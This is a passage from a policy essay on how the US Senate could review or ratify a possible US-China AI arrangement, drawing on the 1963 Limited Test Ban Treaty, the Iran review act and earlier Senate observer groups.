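A similar law for AI would have to delay an action that the president needs legal authority to take. For example, Congress could forbid him to relax controls on advanced chips for 60 days after he reached any AI understanding with China, and require him to submit every related text and side promise during that time. The delay would matter if he had offered chips in return for limits on AI. It would do little about a bare promise to exchange warnings, which he could keep without relaxing any controls.

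Trump might also veto the review law itself. If all 56 Democrats voted to override him, the Senate would still need 11 Republicans, the same number as for a treaty. Obama dropped his opposition to the 2015 review bill once it was clear that many Democrats supported it.

### Did informal steps lead to the 1963 test ban?

Supporters argue that informal arrangements give governments the habits and data needed for a treaty. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended its parties' nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, is a good test of that claim.

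Before the 1958 moratorium, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and agreed on the outline of a system for detecting nuclear tests. Diplomats then spent years arguing about it. By early 1963, the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The talks had shown that the problem was underground testing. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, but neither could reliably distinguish every small underground test from an earthquake.

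The negotiators solved this by leaving underground tests out. The United States and Britain had already proposed a draft of this partial ban in August 1962. The three governments returned to the idea in Moscow in July 1963 and finished the text in less than two weeks. The Senate approved it 80 to 19 on 24 September, 50 days after it was signed.

The earlier scientific work and draft text saved time, but the moratorium itself may not have helped. It ended without a treaty, and the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout then gave both governments stronger reasons to agree.

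An AI incident channel could produce similar evidence about reporting. After two years, senators could ask how many incidents each side had reported and whether its first explanations were accurate. The channel would reveal almost nothing about hidden chips or secret training runs. The two governments would need something closer to the Geneva scientists' work to learn about those, such as a joint attempt to measure agreed training jobs from outside a data centre.

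### Could an informal arrangement replace a treaty?

The test ban also supports the opposite argument, that a partial success reduces the pressure for a full one. Once atmospheric tests ended, Americans had much less reason to worry about fallout in their children's milk. Testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A comprehensive ban didn't open for signature until 1996. That partial step was a treaty, but an informal arrangement could reduce pressure in the same way. Since the early 1990s, for instance, a senator who opposes the comprehensive ban has been able to point out that the United States isn't testing anyway.

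Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway write that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow treaties and binding executive agreements. That is consistent with non-binding agreements displacing binding ones, but doesn't prove it. If 67 Senate votes have become harder to win, treaties would decline and informal agreements would grow, even if the growth didn't cause the decline. Many non-binding agreements also cover routine cooperation that no president would have sent to the Senate.

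There is better evidence that members of Congress resent being bypassed. Congress passed the original Case-Zablocki Act because it thought presidents were avoiding the treaty process, and it passed the Iran review act while Obama was still negotiating. But it's hard to tell how many votes this resentment changes. Most Republicans who complained about Obama's procedure on Iran also opposed the deal itself, and would probably have voted against it as a treaty.

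For AI, the risk that an informal arrangement will replace a treaty depends on what the arrangement does. An incident channel leaves both countries free to build whatever they like, so anyone who wanted a cap would still want one. But a working mutual pause would provide much of a cap's benefit, and a president might not want to risk the pause by seeking a Senate vote that could fail with Beijing watching. Supporters of a treaty could put an end date on the pause to keep up the pressure for one, but that would make cheating more attractive.

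The channel is therefore worth opening even for people who mainly want a treaty. A promise that senators learn about late, especially one about chips, would endanger a later vote more than the channel would.

### Preparing the Senate before there is a treaty

Presidents have had some success when they brought senators into negotiations early. Woodrow Wilson took no senators to the Paris peace talks in 1919, and the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. In 1945 the American delegation that negotiated the United Nations Charter included Tom Connally, a Democrat, and Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who had once opposed American involvement abroad. The Senate approved the charter 89 to 2. John F. Kennedy sent six senators from both parties to Moscow for the signing of the test ban treaty.

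The most useful model for AI is the Arms Control Observer Group, which Senate leaders of both parties created in 1985. Its members travelled to Geneva during the nuclear talks with the Soviet Union and questioned the negotiators, but did not negotiate. The group may have helped the INF Treaty through the Senate three years later, though Ronald Reagan's reputation as a hawk probably helped more. Observers can at least identify an unacceptable clause while officials can still change it.

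An AI group could include Chris Coons and Steve Daines, but also a critic such as Cotton or Pete Ricketts. A critic might leak the terms or use them to attack the president, but he could also give a treaty the endorsement it needs.

The administration could start early briefings with the incident channel. The State Department's rules encourage officials to identify important non-binding instruments while they are still negotiating them, but don't require them to send drafts to Congress. The administration could show the committees the channel's draft rules, then brief them in private every three months on each warning sent or received. The Pentagon could do the same with the military memorandum despite its exemption. In its 2022 report on the amended act, the Foreign Relations Committee said that reporting "does not replace consultation with Congress".

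Congress could meanwhile pass a federal law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to the government within hours. If negotiators promised China this law before Congress had passed it, they would irritate the people whose votes they needed. In the amended Case-Zablocki Act, Congress stated its view that the executive branch should not commit to specific legislative text without congressional authorisation. Passing the law first would also give senators incident reports to examine when they considered a treaty. If all 56 Democrats in the new Senate supported the bill, it would need only four Republican votes to end debate, but it would also need Trump's signature.
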